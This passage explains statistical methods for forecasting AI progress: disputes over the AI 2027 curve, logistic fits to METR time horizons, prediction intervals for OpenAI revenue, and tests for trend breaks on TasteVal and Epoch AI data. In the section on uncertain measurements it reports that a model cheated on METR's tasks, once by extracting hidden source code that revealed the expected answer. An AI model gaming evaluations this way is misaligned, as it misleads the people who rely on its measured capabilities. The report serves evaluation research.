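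### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

One method in *AI 2027* projected the growth of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate until AI systems could do the work of an AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and another 40% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the equation behind the faster curve. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the time needed for n doublings is

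T₀ + T₀(1−α) + T₀(1−α)² + … = T₀(1 − (1−α)^n)/α

As n increases, the total approaches T₀/α and never exceeds it. Solving for the time horizon, H, gives

H(t) = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1−α))

This is a hyperbolic curve. The central estimates were a starting horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, a first doubling time of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1. With that doubling time and α, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length.

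The forecast therefore depends heavily on α and surprisingly little on how capable AI is today. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the required horizon at ten years. The table below shows how long the curve takes to reach that horizon, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and without the model's other adjustments.

| Reduction in each doubling time | From 15 minutes | From 15 nanoseconds |
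|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 73 months | 234 months |
| 5% | 51 months | 84 months |
| 10% | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months |

With the 10% reduction, starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes delays the result by only eight months. When a Reddit user made the same change in the full simulation, the most likely date for the new AI systems was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

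The original model fixed α at 10% without allowing for uncertainty. One justification for the model was the claim that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts this because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks. Another was the faster progress of 2024–2025, but that evidence comes from few AI models and would fit many other curves, including a one-time switch to a faster exponential.

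Running the curve backwards provides another check. The doubling time lengthens by a tenth of a month for every month into the past, so it would have been 11.7 months six years before the start. The curve implies about nine doublings over those six years, compared with about ten on METR's seven-month trend. On this rough count, the basic curve and a plain exponential are both compatible with the past.

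The full model did worse because it contained a second source of acceleration. It assumed that better AI was also speeding up research, so research must have been slower in the past. titotal objected that this implied much slower past progress than actually occurred. One proposed remedy was to model human and AI contributions separately and let only the AI contribution accelerate. The AI contribution would then shrink towards zero further back in time, while the human contribution remained.

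Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, acknowledged mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They still considered it a serious possibility that AI systems of this kind would arrive by 2027. Lifland agreed that there was reason to distrust the forecast because the authors had set so many parameters by judgement, but did not think simple extrapolation was a workable alternative. He later said that corrections prompted by the critique might move the median date significantly.

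A revised version of the model, published in June 2025, allowed α to vary. According to titotal, it addressed some of the objections but not most. Varying α makes the forecast range better reflect the uncertainty about α, but the range still depends on which values the forecasters consider plausible. The past data cannot narrow those values much if an exponential fits the data about as well.

### A logistic curve for the same data

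Ge and colleagues used METR's data to argue that growth is slowing. METR had found that an exponential curve fitted the data substantially better than linear or hyperbolic curves. It had also tried a logistic curve, but reported an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their own logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their curve put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

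They also built a model that multiplies two components, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for the gain from reasoning. For the components, they tried logistic curves, exponentials and flexible curves called splines. The table gives the mean squared error of each model, where a lower figure means a closer fit.

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Two components, logistic | 204 |
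| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two components, splines | 512 |
| Two components, exponential | 2,875 |

The single logistic curve has less than a tenth of the error of METR's exponential, but the comparison is unfair. Ge and colleagues fitted the logistic curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its exponential to the horizon's logarithm. A 10% error is 12 minutes for a two-hour horizon and 0.6 seconds for a six-second one, so squared errors in the horizon depend almost entirely on the latest models. METR's exponential accounts for 98% of the variation in the horizon's logarithm.

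In the last row of the table, the model with two exponential components has more than eight times the error of METR's curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to AI models' success rates on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. If fitted to the horizons, it should be able to do at least as well as METR's curve, which it reproduces exactly when its reasoning component is set to zero.

They acknowledge that the methods are not comparable, that their component models have more parameters than METR's, and that they evaluated every fit on the data used to produce it. Even the single logistic curve has three parameters, while an exponential has two. They say they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

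New data can separate these models much better than the original 15 points. The single logistic curve has its inflection point in June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at that point, so this one implies that horizons will never exceed twice its June 2025 value. Even one AI model with a horizon well above that limit would be strong evidence against the curve. The two-component model is harder to reject. It puts the inflection points for basic ability and reasoning in November 2024 and June 2026, and its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026. If horizons kept rising after that, its supporters could say that another breakthrough had arrived. To make the model testable, they would have to state in advance what would count as a breakthrough and how often to expect one.

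### A statistical test for explosive growth

Economists have a formal test for explosive growth, which they use mainly to look for bubbles in asset prices. It estimates ρ in the equation y(t) = a + ρy(t−1) + shock, where ρ is 1 for a random walk, lower for a series that returns to an average, and higher for an explosive series. The test is right-tailed, so it rejects the random walk only when the evidence points to a ρ above 1. Stella (2026), in *ECHO*, a thesis on AI investment, explains that Phillips, Shi and Yu's version repeats the test over many stretches of the data, so it can detect and date several explosive episodes. For AI revenue or compute, the analyst would first have to take logarithms. Otherwise even steady exponential growth would count as explosive, since a series that doubles every year has a ρ of 2. The test would also need a long series of regularly spaced observations,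 measured in the same way throughout. Share prices are available for every trading day, but OpenAI has published only three year-end revenue figures, and METR's 15 leading models appeared at irregular intervals over almost seven years.

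## How wide the band must be when the series is short

OpenAI's three year-end revenue figures give only two annual growth rates. Someone who judges forecasts by a series' own past can argue that even this record is the most relevant evidence about OpenAI, while those who prefer to look at other companies can reply that a band from $47 billion to $8.5 trillion is so wide that almost any forecast would fall inside it. They disagree about whether so few observations can support a band narrow enough to flag a forecast.

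### A growth rate and a future value

Some published ranges are much narrower. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated from 19 months of run rates that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.2-fold a year, with an interval from 3.0 to 3.4. Epoch labels this a 90% prediction interval, but it is an interval for the growth rate. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) distinguishes a confidence interval, which is for a fixed but unknown quantity such as the drift, from a prediction interval, which is for a value that does not exist yet.

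Confusing the two can reverse the result of a test. Suppose an analyst starts from revenue of $20 billion at the end of 2025 and assumes it grows 3.0- to 3.4-fold a year, which gives $540–790 billion by the end of 2028. OpenAI's projection for that year corresponds to a year-end run rate of about $138 billion, so the analyst would flag it as far too low.

Epoch AI calculated its interval by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data points collected. The analyst usually draws a new dataset of the same size at random from the original points, so that some points appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the trend again. Epoch AI used 5,000 such samples, and its interval covers the middle 90% of the fitted growth rates.

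This shows how much the slope changes when some of the reported figures are counted twice and others are left out. It does not account for any shock to revenue after August 2025. It also treats the trend's start date as known, although a statistical procedure chose it from the same data.

The interval may be too narrow even for the growth rate. Under a random walk, a good month raises every later figure, so the points can lie close to a straight line whose slope depends heavily on luck. Resampling reuses the one observed history, so it cannot show what the slope would have been with different shocks. If the yearly volatility were 0.30, 19 months of data would give a 90% interval of 2.2- to 4.7-fold growth a year, even for an analyst who knew the volatility exactly.

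Chatfield warns that resampling the observations in a time series makes no sense, because they are not independent. Statisticians usually resample the errors around a fitted model instead, which makes the result depend more on that model. Chatfield cites a 1995 study by Meade and Islam that compared three ways of calculating intervals for growth curves and found the bootstrapped ones "far too narrow".

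OpenAI's revenue has so far stayed close to the fitted trend. Growth of 3.0- to 3.4-fold a year would have raised revenue from $13 billion in August 2025 to between $47 billion and $54 billion by the end of September 2026, and the actual run rate that month was almost $50 billion. One success over 14 months supports the trend, but it cannot show how often a range this narrow would contain the outcome.

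### Why monthly figures help less than they seem to

An obvious remedy for a short series is to use monthly figures instead of yearly ones. Two years of data would then supply 24 growth rates instead of two. But the estimated drift depends only on the first and last figures, however many lie between them. If K is the yearly volatility, then

standard error of the drift = K ÷ √(years of data)

Using monthly data gives the same standard error. Each monthly shock has a standard deviation of K/√12, so the average of 24 monthly changes estimates the monthly drift with a standard error of K/(12√2). Multiplying by 12 gives K/√2 for the yearly rate. If the series is a random walk, fitting a line through all the monthly points gives a slope whose variance is about 20% larger than that of the estimate from the first and last points alone.

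Müller and Watson make a similar point about economic data in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (2016). With 60 years of data, uncertainty about average growth over the next 30 years depends almost entirely on swings that last longer than about ten years. Daily figures over the same period contain no more of those swings than annual figures do.

Monthly figures improve the estimate of volatility, which could make OpenAI's band much narrower. With 24 monthly growth rates instead of two yearly ones, the multiplier for a 95% band falls from 12.7 to 2.07. If those rates also implied a yearly volatility of 0.075, the band for the end of 2028 would shrink to between $415 billion and $965 billion, and OpenAI's projection would be far below it.

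That calculation is valid only if monthly shocks are independent and the figures are accurate. If good months tend to follow good months, scaling up the monthly volatility by √12 understates the yearly volatility. Errors in the figures make it overstate the yearly volatility, because a figure that is too high raises one growth rate and lowers the next, by an amount that can be large compared with a month's real change. If each figure had an independent error of about 5%, a true yearly volatility of 0.075 would be estimated as 0.26 from monthly data, but only about 0.10 from yearly data.

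### Changing one assumption at a time

The earlier band for OpenAI came from Farmer and Lafond's formula with a drift of 1.15, a volatility of 0.075 and independent shocks. The table shows the effect of changing one of these choices. The median is about $630 billion in every row.

| Change | Band for the end of 2028 | Projection ($138 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $47 billion to $8.5 trillion | Inside |
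| 90% band instead of 95% | $174 billion to $2.3 trillion | Too low |
| Volatility of 0.075 treated as exact | $424 billion to $943 billion | Too low |
| Shocks partly carry over (θ = 0.63) | $32 billion to $12.6 trillion | Inside |
| Volatility of 0.56, treated as exact | $31 billion to $12.8 trillion | Inside |
| Volatility of 0.90, treated as exact | $5 billion to $77 trillion | Inside |

The projection is not above any of these bands. Whether it falls below the band depends on choices that the data do little to settle. Moving from a 95% band to a 90% band is enough to change the result. Chatfield generally prefers 90% or 80% intervals because 95% intervals depend more on the tails of the assumed distribution.

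The last two rows use volatility estimated from other technologies. The 0.90 comes from Farmer and Lafond's line relating volatility to the rate of improvement across 53 technologies. The multiplier falls to 1.96 because the analyst no longer estimates volatility from two numbers, but the band still extends about 120-fold above and below the median.

Borrowing this line is doubtful for several reasons besides the fact that it describes costs. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected drift and volatility to be related. Only one technology, DNA sequencing, lies near the relevant end of the line, and its drift of −0.84 and volatility of 0.83 were estimated from 13 years of data. The next fastest, the hard disk, had a drift of −0.58 and a volatility of 0.32, while the line predicts 0.46. OpenAI's growth is faster than any of the 53 technologies' rates of change, so the line has to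 extend beyond all the data. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the same points on logarithmic scales. It gives a volatility of 0.56 instead of 0.9, which narrows the band from 120-fold to 20-fold on either side.

Additional years of data would help more than a better borrowed number. The next table shows how far a 95% band extends three years ahead for an invented series with an estimated volatility of 0.30.

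| Past growth rates | Multiplier | Band either side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | about 34,000-fold |
| 3 | 4.30 | 24-fold |
| 4 | 3.18 | 8.9-fold |
| 5 | 2.78 | 6.2-fold |
| 10 | 2.26 | 3.8-fold |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 2.8-fold |

Most of the improvement comes from the third, fourth and fifth growth rates. With five, the test is weak, but it could flag a forecast more than about six times the median. Farmer and Lafond also used five in most of their hindcasts, which is evidence that a band built on so few observations can work, at least for costs.

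### How often bands contain the outcome

A band can also be too narrow when the series is long. In *Prediction intervals too narrow*, on R-bloggers, the statistician Rob Hyndman reports tests of exponential smoothing, a common forecasting method, on data not used to fit the models. Intervals that should have contained 95% of the outcomes contained between 71% and 87%.

Chatfield gives five possible reasons for results like this:

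1. The errors may not follow a normal distribution. He cites a study of series from the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods, as evidence that errors can be lopsided.
2. The forecast may depend on other variables that also have to be forecast.
3. The analyst may have chosen the wrong model.
4. The analyst has to estimate the model's parameters.
5. The model may change, either during the period of the data or afterwards.

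The t distribution in Farmer and Lafond's formula deals with the fourth problem. Chatfield considers this problem minor in most applications, but he has longer series in mind. He says that it could matter with fewer than about 50 observations, and that using a t distribution makes little difference unless there are fewer than about 20. For OpenAI, with two growth rates, using a t distribution widens the band more than sixfold on a log scale.

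The third problem, error from choosing the form of the model, is harder to put into a formula. *Five different sources of error* (2016) describes a simulation that isolates it. When the analyst knew the correct form and estimated only the parameters, 80% and 95% intervals contained slightly fewer outcomes than they should have. When software also chose the form from the data, the intervals did noticeably worse, and the gap widened as the forecasts reached further ahead.

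In practice the gap can be much larger. Chatfield describes how the statistician David Draper assessed ten economic models that used data up to 1980 to predict the price of oil in 1990. The predictions often differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total uncertainty to what might happen if the chosen model was right, and an interval normally covers only that part.

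Chatfield's *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (1993) compares a model in which the series returns to an average with one in which it does not. Both fitted the data plausibly, but the second gave much wider intervals, and a large rise near the end of the data made those intervals the more realistic. The choice of model changed the width far more than uncertainty about the parameters did.

Searching through many models makes the problem worse, because the best-fitting model fits well partly by chance. In *The Validation Crisis*, a self-published book, Saks (2026) proposes widening the intervals around forecasts of AI capability to allow for the number of variations that forecasters tried. Saks had preregistered a prediction that the method would widen one well-known forecast's interval by a factor of at least 2.3, but the actual factor was 1.285.

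### Long-run averages from short samples

Müller and Watson designed a method for forecasts that reach far ahead relative to the length of the record. They reduce the data to the average growth rate and 12 weighted averages, each of which picks out slow swings of a particular length. They discard the faster movements, which contain little information about long-run growth and can distort a model fitted to them. Diebold (2014), in *Discussion of Mueller and Watson*, lists this as one of the method's two main advances, along with an interval that allows for uncertainty about how the series behaves over long periods.

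In the simplest case, growth varies around a constant average and shocks to growth fade quickly. The interval for average growth over the next τ periods is then

past average ± t × s × √(1/τ + 1/m)

where m is the number of past growth rates, s is the volatility estimated from the 12 weighted averages, and t is the multiplier for 12 degrees of freedom. Multiplying by τ converts average growth into total growth and turns the square root into √(τ + τ²/m), which is the √A of Farmer and Lafond's formula. The two methods differ here only in how they estimate volatility.

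The full method also allows the average itself to change over time. It widens the interval enough to give the stated coverage for each of many degrees of persistence. Müller and Watson tested both versions on daily financial data, using 260 days to forecast the average over the next 130. The table gives the share of outcomes inside 90% intervals.

| Series | Constant average | Full method |
|---|---|---|
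| US share returns | 88% | 93% |
| Squared share returns | 69% | 88% |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 24% | 85% |

The simple formula works well for share returns, which vary around a fairly stable average. It fails badly for interest rates, which can stay high or low for years. These results come from 178 separate periods for shares and 115 for interest rates, so they are much more reliable than any available for AI.

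A band with a constant drift may be about right if AI growth rates behave like share returns, but it could miss the outcome most of the time if they wander as interest rates do. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts give mild support for using such a band for technology costs, but no comparable test exists for AI revenue. OpenAI's yearly figures are too few to show which pattern AI growth follows, since 12 weighted averages require at least 13 growth rates.

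### Bands without an assumed distribution

Conformal prediction avoids assuming that errors follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape. The analyst makes forecasts for n cases that played no part in fitting the model, ranks the errors by size, and uses one of the largest as the half-width of the band. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the chance that it is no larger than the biggest of the n is

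n ÷ (n + 1)

No finite band built this way can guarantee more. Five errors guarantee at most 83%, and a guarantee of 95% needs at least 19.

Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath (2026), in *Code, Capital, and Clusters*, used conformal prediction to forecast the number of AI companies and universities in the United Kingdom. They had annual data from 2000 to 2024, chose their models by accuracy in 2020–2024, and then refitted them to the whole series. They forecast 4,651 organisations by 2030, with a 95% interval from 4,323 to 4,979.

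The paper does not state how many errors were used to set the width of the band. If only the five validation years were used, the band can guarantee at most 83% coverage. Adding errors from earlier years would not be enough for the 2030 forecast, which looks six years ahead. A 25-year record contains only 19 pairs of years that are six years apart, so getting 19 errors would mean making the first forecast from a single year's figure.

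The guarantee also holds only if future errors are similar to past ones, which is doubtful for a growing series. For the model that Ashraf and colleagues chose to forecast dissolutions, the average error was about 4 organisations in 2000–2019 and 10 in 2020–2024. Part of the increase is normal because models usually fit their training data better than new data, but the number of dissolutions was also rising. The interval for the yearly dissolution rate in 2030 runs from −0.17% to 4.60%, although a negative rate is impossible. The interval for active organisations reaches 5,149, which is higher than the upper end of the interval for all registered organisations.

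Without an assumed distribution, OpenAI's two growth rates support an even weaker claim. If yearly growth rates are equally likely to come in any order of size, the third has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the first two. The 95% level of OpenAI's band therefore comes from assuming that shocks are normal, and two growth rates are too few to test that assumption.

### When the figures themselves are uncertain

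The calculations so far mostly treat the published figures as correct. Epoch AI takes some of its revenue data from press reports that rely on insiders or leaked documents, and rates each figure "Confident" or "Likely". It warns that companies may misstate their results or count revenue differently. Bootstrapping captures some of the scatter from random errors, but it cannot detect an error that affects every figure the same way.

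An error in the latest figure distorts the forecast most because it changes both the starting point and the drift. If that figure is wrong by e in logarithms, the forecast for τ years ahead is wrong by e × (1 + τ/m). The two accounts of OpenAI's run rate in September 2026, $50 billion and $70 billion, differ by a factor of 1.4. If a change of definition raised only the latest figure by that factor, a three-year forecast from two growth rates (τ = 3, m = 2) would rise 2.3-fold, compared with 1.4-fold if the change raised every figure equally. Whether a forecast turned out to be right can also depend on the definition. The trend from August 2025 gave a range of $47–54 billion for September 2026, which includes $50 billion but falls well short of $70 billion.

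Capability measurements can be even less certain. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts to cheat.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Implied doubling time |
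|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.4 months |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.5 months |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given | about a month or less |

The last column is a rough comparison with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had released about seven months earlier. METR put that model's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. An analyst who estimated the drift from these two models could get a growth rate three times as high by changing the scoring rule.

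The standard interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes both other estimates because it covers only the uncertainty that remains once the scoring rule is fixed. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three values robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge one doubtful measurement, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it is not independent evidence that the trend has continued.

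## How to tell a change of regime from chance

METR's time horizons appear to grow at different rates depending on the calculation's starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the doubling time for three starting years, on its original tasks and on a larger, revised set.

| First models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
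| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

On the revised tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Two more years of growth would take the horizon to 70 hours at the 2019 rate, 255 hours at the 2023 rate and about 1,600 hours at the 2024 rate. A forecast of 1,000 hours is therefore 14 times the median of a null model that uses the 2019 rate, but well below the median of one that uses the 2024 rate.

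The right starting year depends on whether the series has had a structural break. If growth sped up in 2024, the older data lower the estimated drift and make the whole band too low. If it did not, starting in 2024 discards most of the record, and the analyst may mistake a few strong models for a change in trend. A shorter record also makes the estimate less precise. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. With only the data since February 2022, the estimate was 4.4-fold, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

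At first, there was little evidence for a faster METR trend. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put growth in 2023–2025 within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, notes that METR's early suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 was based on only six data points. Part of the later change comes from a revision of the task set, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, making the trend line steeper. The estimates have changed little since then as more data have been added. Poleg, who tracks METR's results, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, using models up to April 2026.

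### A break at a known date

The standard test for a break comes from the economist Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. It applies when the analyst already has a date in mind, and for a growth trend it works like this:

1. Fit one straight line to the logarithms of the whole series and add up the squared distances from it. Call the total S₁.
2. Fit separate lines to the data before and after the date, and add up the squared distances from both. Call the total S₂.
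3. Calculate

F = [(S₁ − S₂) ÷ 2] ÷ [S₂ ÷ (n − 4)]

where n is the number of data points. Two lines have four parameters, two more than one line, so they always fit at least as well. The top of the fraction is the improvement per extra parameter, and the bottom is the scatter that remains. If there was no break, F is usually close to 1. With 17 data points it exceeds 3.8 only 5% of the time.

That 5% is correct only if the errors are independent and normal, and only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. The analyst could, for example, use the date a law changed or a factory opened. But in AI, people usually notice that a chart has become steeper and then look for the date when the change began.

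### Searching for the date

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) shows how analysts handle an unknown date. The benchmark measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight machine-learning research tasks. The AI model under test proposes experiments, and a second AI model, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the results. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline.

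The main score is the compute multiplier, the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the time the AI model needed. A model that needs 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored 2.30.

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted a trend to the 17 models that were at the frontier when released. A single line through the logarithms of the models' scores explained 82% of the variation (R² = 0.82). Its errors had a pattern, with scores below the line in the middle of the period and above it at both ends, as happens when slow growth is followed by fast growth.

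They then ran Chow's test at every release date that left at least three models on each side and kept the date with the largest F. The winner was 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Six of the models came out before that date and 11 on or after it. Separate lines for the two groups had an R² of 0.96. The total variation cancels out of Chow's formula, so the R² values are enough to check the result:

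F ≈ [(0.96 − 0.82) ÷ 2] ÷ [(1 − 0.96) ÷ 13] ≈ 23

The published value, from unrounded figures, is 26.5.

The largest of a dozen F values is likely to be high even when nothing has changed, so the usual threshold of 3.8 is too low. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, developed the theory for tests of this kind and tabulated thresholds for long series. Andrews (2003), in a correction to that paper, reported that the thresholds for models with eight changing parameters had been too low, so a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time raised them 8.4% of the time.

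With only 17 points, simulating critical values is safer than taking them from a table meant for long series. Jaffe and Sherburn generated 3,000 artificial series with no break in trend by adding randomly drawn errors from the single-line fit back onto that line. They repeated the full search for a break on each series and compared its largest F value with the 26.5 from the real data. Fewer than 0.1% of the artificial series reached that value (p < 0.001).

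A second score from the same benchmark shows the size of the correction most clearly. Its largest F was 7.2, which would have a p-value of about 0.008 if the date had been fixed in advance, and most researchers would then report a break. After allowing for the search over dates, the p-value was 0.12.

The simulation favours finding a break in one way: it draws the errors at random, which assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of the previous model's. This is a trend-stationary null model. A random walk with constant drift can stay above or below a straight line for a long time, so a search will often find a "break" in one. An analyst who prefers that null model should simulate random walks and would get a larger p-value, but nobody has published one for TasteVal.

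### What the two TasteVal scores imply

The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months afterwards. To get an interval for the new pace, Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and the runs within them 1,000 times. When they chose the break date afresh each time, the 95% interval was 1.7 to 5.0 months. With the date fixed at 11 December 2025, it was 2.3 to 4.8 months. Over one year, the first interval corresponds to growth of 5- to 133-fold and the second to 6- to 37-fold. Treating a date found by searching as if it were known therefore makes the interval too narrow. The break fell on that date in only 48% of the resampled datasets, and at the release of GPT-5.4 three months later in another 20%.

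In nearly every variation of the method that Jaffe and Sherburn tried, at least 91% of the resampled datasets still showed a break. The exception was leaving out the two newest models, which lowered the share to 82%. The score uses different reference points for models of different ages, which could create an artificial bend, but those reference points change around late 2024 and mid-2026, not in December 2025.

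The second score, the performance multiplier, compares the quality of the final result with the expert's, regardless of speed. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and its p-value was 0.12. The same runs therefore gave strong evidence of a break on the first score but weak evidence on the second.

Final results may have started improving faster too, though their pace increased much less than the compute multiplier's. The largest F for this score also fell on 11 December 2025, and separate lines through the published scores give doubling times of about 28 months before that date and 11 months after it. With 17 models, a change of that size is hard to tell from chance, so a p-value of 0.12 does not show that the pace stayed constant.

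One possible reason for the gap is that experiments bring smaller gains as a run goes on. If the expert's last 20 hours added little, a model that finishes slightly ahead will have passed the expert's final score much earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 finished only 14% ahead of the expert, but its compute multiplier was 2.3. Steady progress in quality could therefore show up as accelerating progress in speed once models approach the expert's level.

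The choice of score greatly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, a model of when AI will take over AI research, its median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the new pace continues and carries over from small tasks on a single chip to research in the leading laboratories.

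### Weighing one line against two

Another way to decide between one line and two is to give each extra parameter a price. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, does this:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted model. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. With 17 points, ln(n) is 2.83, so an extra parameter has to reduce the second term by at least 2.83 to be worth including.

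Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applied this criterion to the 17 models that set a new record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a single line, and then a line with one bend, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

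The bent line has two more parameters than the straight line, a second slope and the date of the bend. It improved the fit by 9.2 on the formula's scale, and the penalty for the extra parameters was 5.7, which left it ahead by about 3.4 (50.4 against 47.0, with rounding). The exponential of half that lead is roughly the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under the bent line than under the straight one. Epoch AI gives a Bayes factor of 5.7. Someone who had thought the two models equally likely would now put the probability of a bend at about 85%.

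That is moderate evidence, and the criterion may overstate it. The criterion counts the date as one ordinary parameter, although searching through thousands of dates is much more likely to produce a good fit by chance than estimating a slope is. If the date counted as two parameters, the lead would shrink to about 0.6. The TasteVal results show how lenient the criterion can be. For the performance multiplier, it favors two lines over one by about 4 when the date counts as one parameter, even though the simulated search gave a p-value of 0.12. For the compute multiplier, the lead is about 19, and the two methods agree.

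The date is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI suggests that the bend roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, after the interval for the bend ends. METR's data present a similar puzzle. Epoch AI puts the break there in October 2024, but the forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts it in February or March of that year and notes that several models on the faster trend did not reason step by step.

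Later data have supported the faster pace, whatever its cause. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the record on the index rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. At the old rate, it would have risen only about 4 points in that time.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tested for a speed-up by comparing eight types of curve on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to past data and scored its forecasts for the following six months, which penalises curves that fit chance variation in the past. On three of the measures (the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

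A single line fit best on the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working machine-learning code and no other tools. That series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little chance of finding a break. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fit the other three measures well. The comparison therefore makes a constant pace since 2023 look unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the change was sudden or gradual, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine the current rate.

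### How two models changed a trend

By contrast, Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in training compute slowed around 2018 among models that were among the ten largest when they came out. The estimated growth rate after the slowdown depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. It also depends on whether the fitted trend can only change slope at the break or can also jump to a new level.

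| Yearly growth after the break | Bend only | Bend and jump |
|---|---|---|
| With the AlphaGo systems | 3.3-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Without them | 4.2-fold | 4.8-fold |

A single line through the whole period gives 5.3-fold growth a year, with or without the two AlphaGo systems. Models with a break have a better BIC in both cases, by at least 19 points, but the best one has a jump when the AlphaGo systems are included and a bend when they are not. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games, and settled on 4.2-fold growth with a bend. The data are therefore strong evidence that the trend changed, but not of what it changed to. Over five years, the gap between 3.3-fold and 4.8-fold growth becomes a sixfold difference in the forecast.

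Overlooking a slowdown can also make a forecast much too high. Before June 2020, the compute used to train the largest models had been growing 6.9-fold a year. Extending that rate from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, gives about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that month, used an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth as much.

### A break in the last few observations

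The tests above need a reasonable amount of data on both sides of the break. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* explains that the usual searches leave out dates near the start and end of a series. TasteVal required at least three models on each side, and Epoch AI's study of compute required ten. A forecaster usually wants to know about the excluded dates at the end, because a new pace in the latest figures would change the forecast most.

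Andrews (2003), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, designed a test for a new regime that may contain as few as one observation. Chow's test can also handle a few final observations, but it then depends completely on the errors being normally distributed, however long the earlier series is. Averaging many errors gives a nearly normal distribution whatever the distribution of the individual errors, but averaging two or three does not.

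Andrews compares the latest errors with the series' own earlier ones. Suppose an analyst has 24 monthly growth rates and suspects that the last three belong to a new regime. A simplified version of the test goes as follows:

1. Estimate the drift from the first 21 months.
2. Add up the squared errors of the last three months around that drift.
3. Do the same for every run of three consecutive months among the first 21. There are 19 such runs.
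4. The p-value is the share of those runs whose total is at least as large as that of the last three months.

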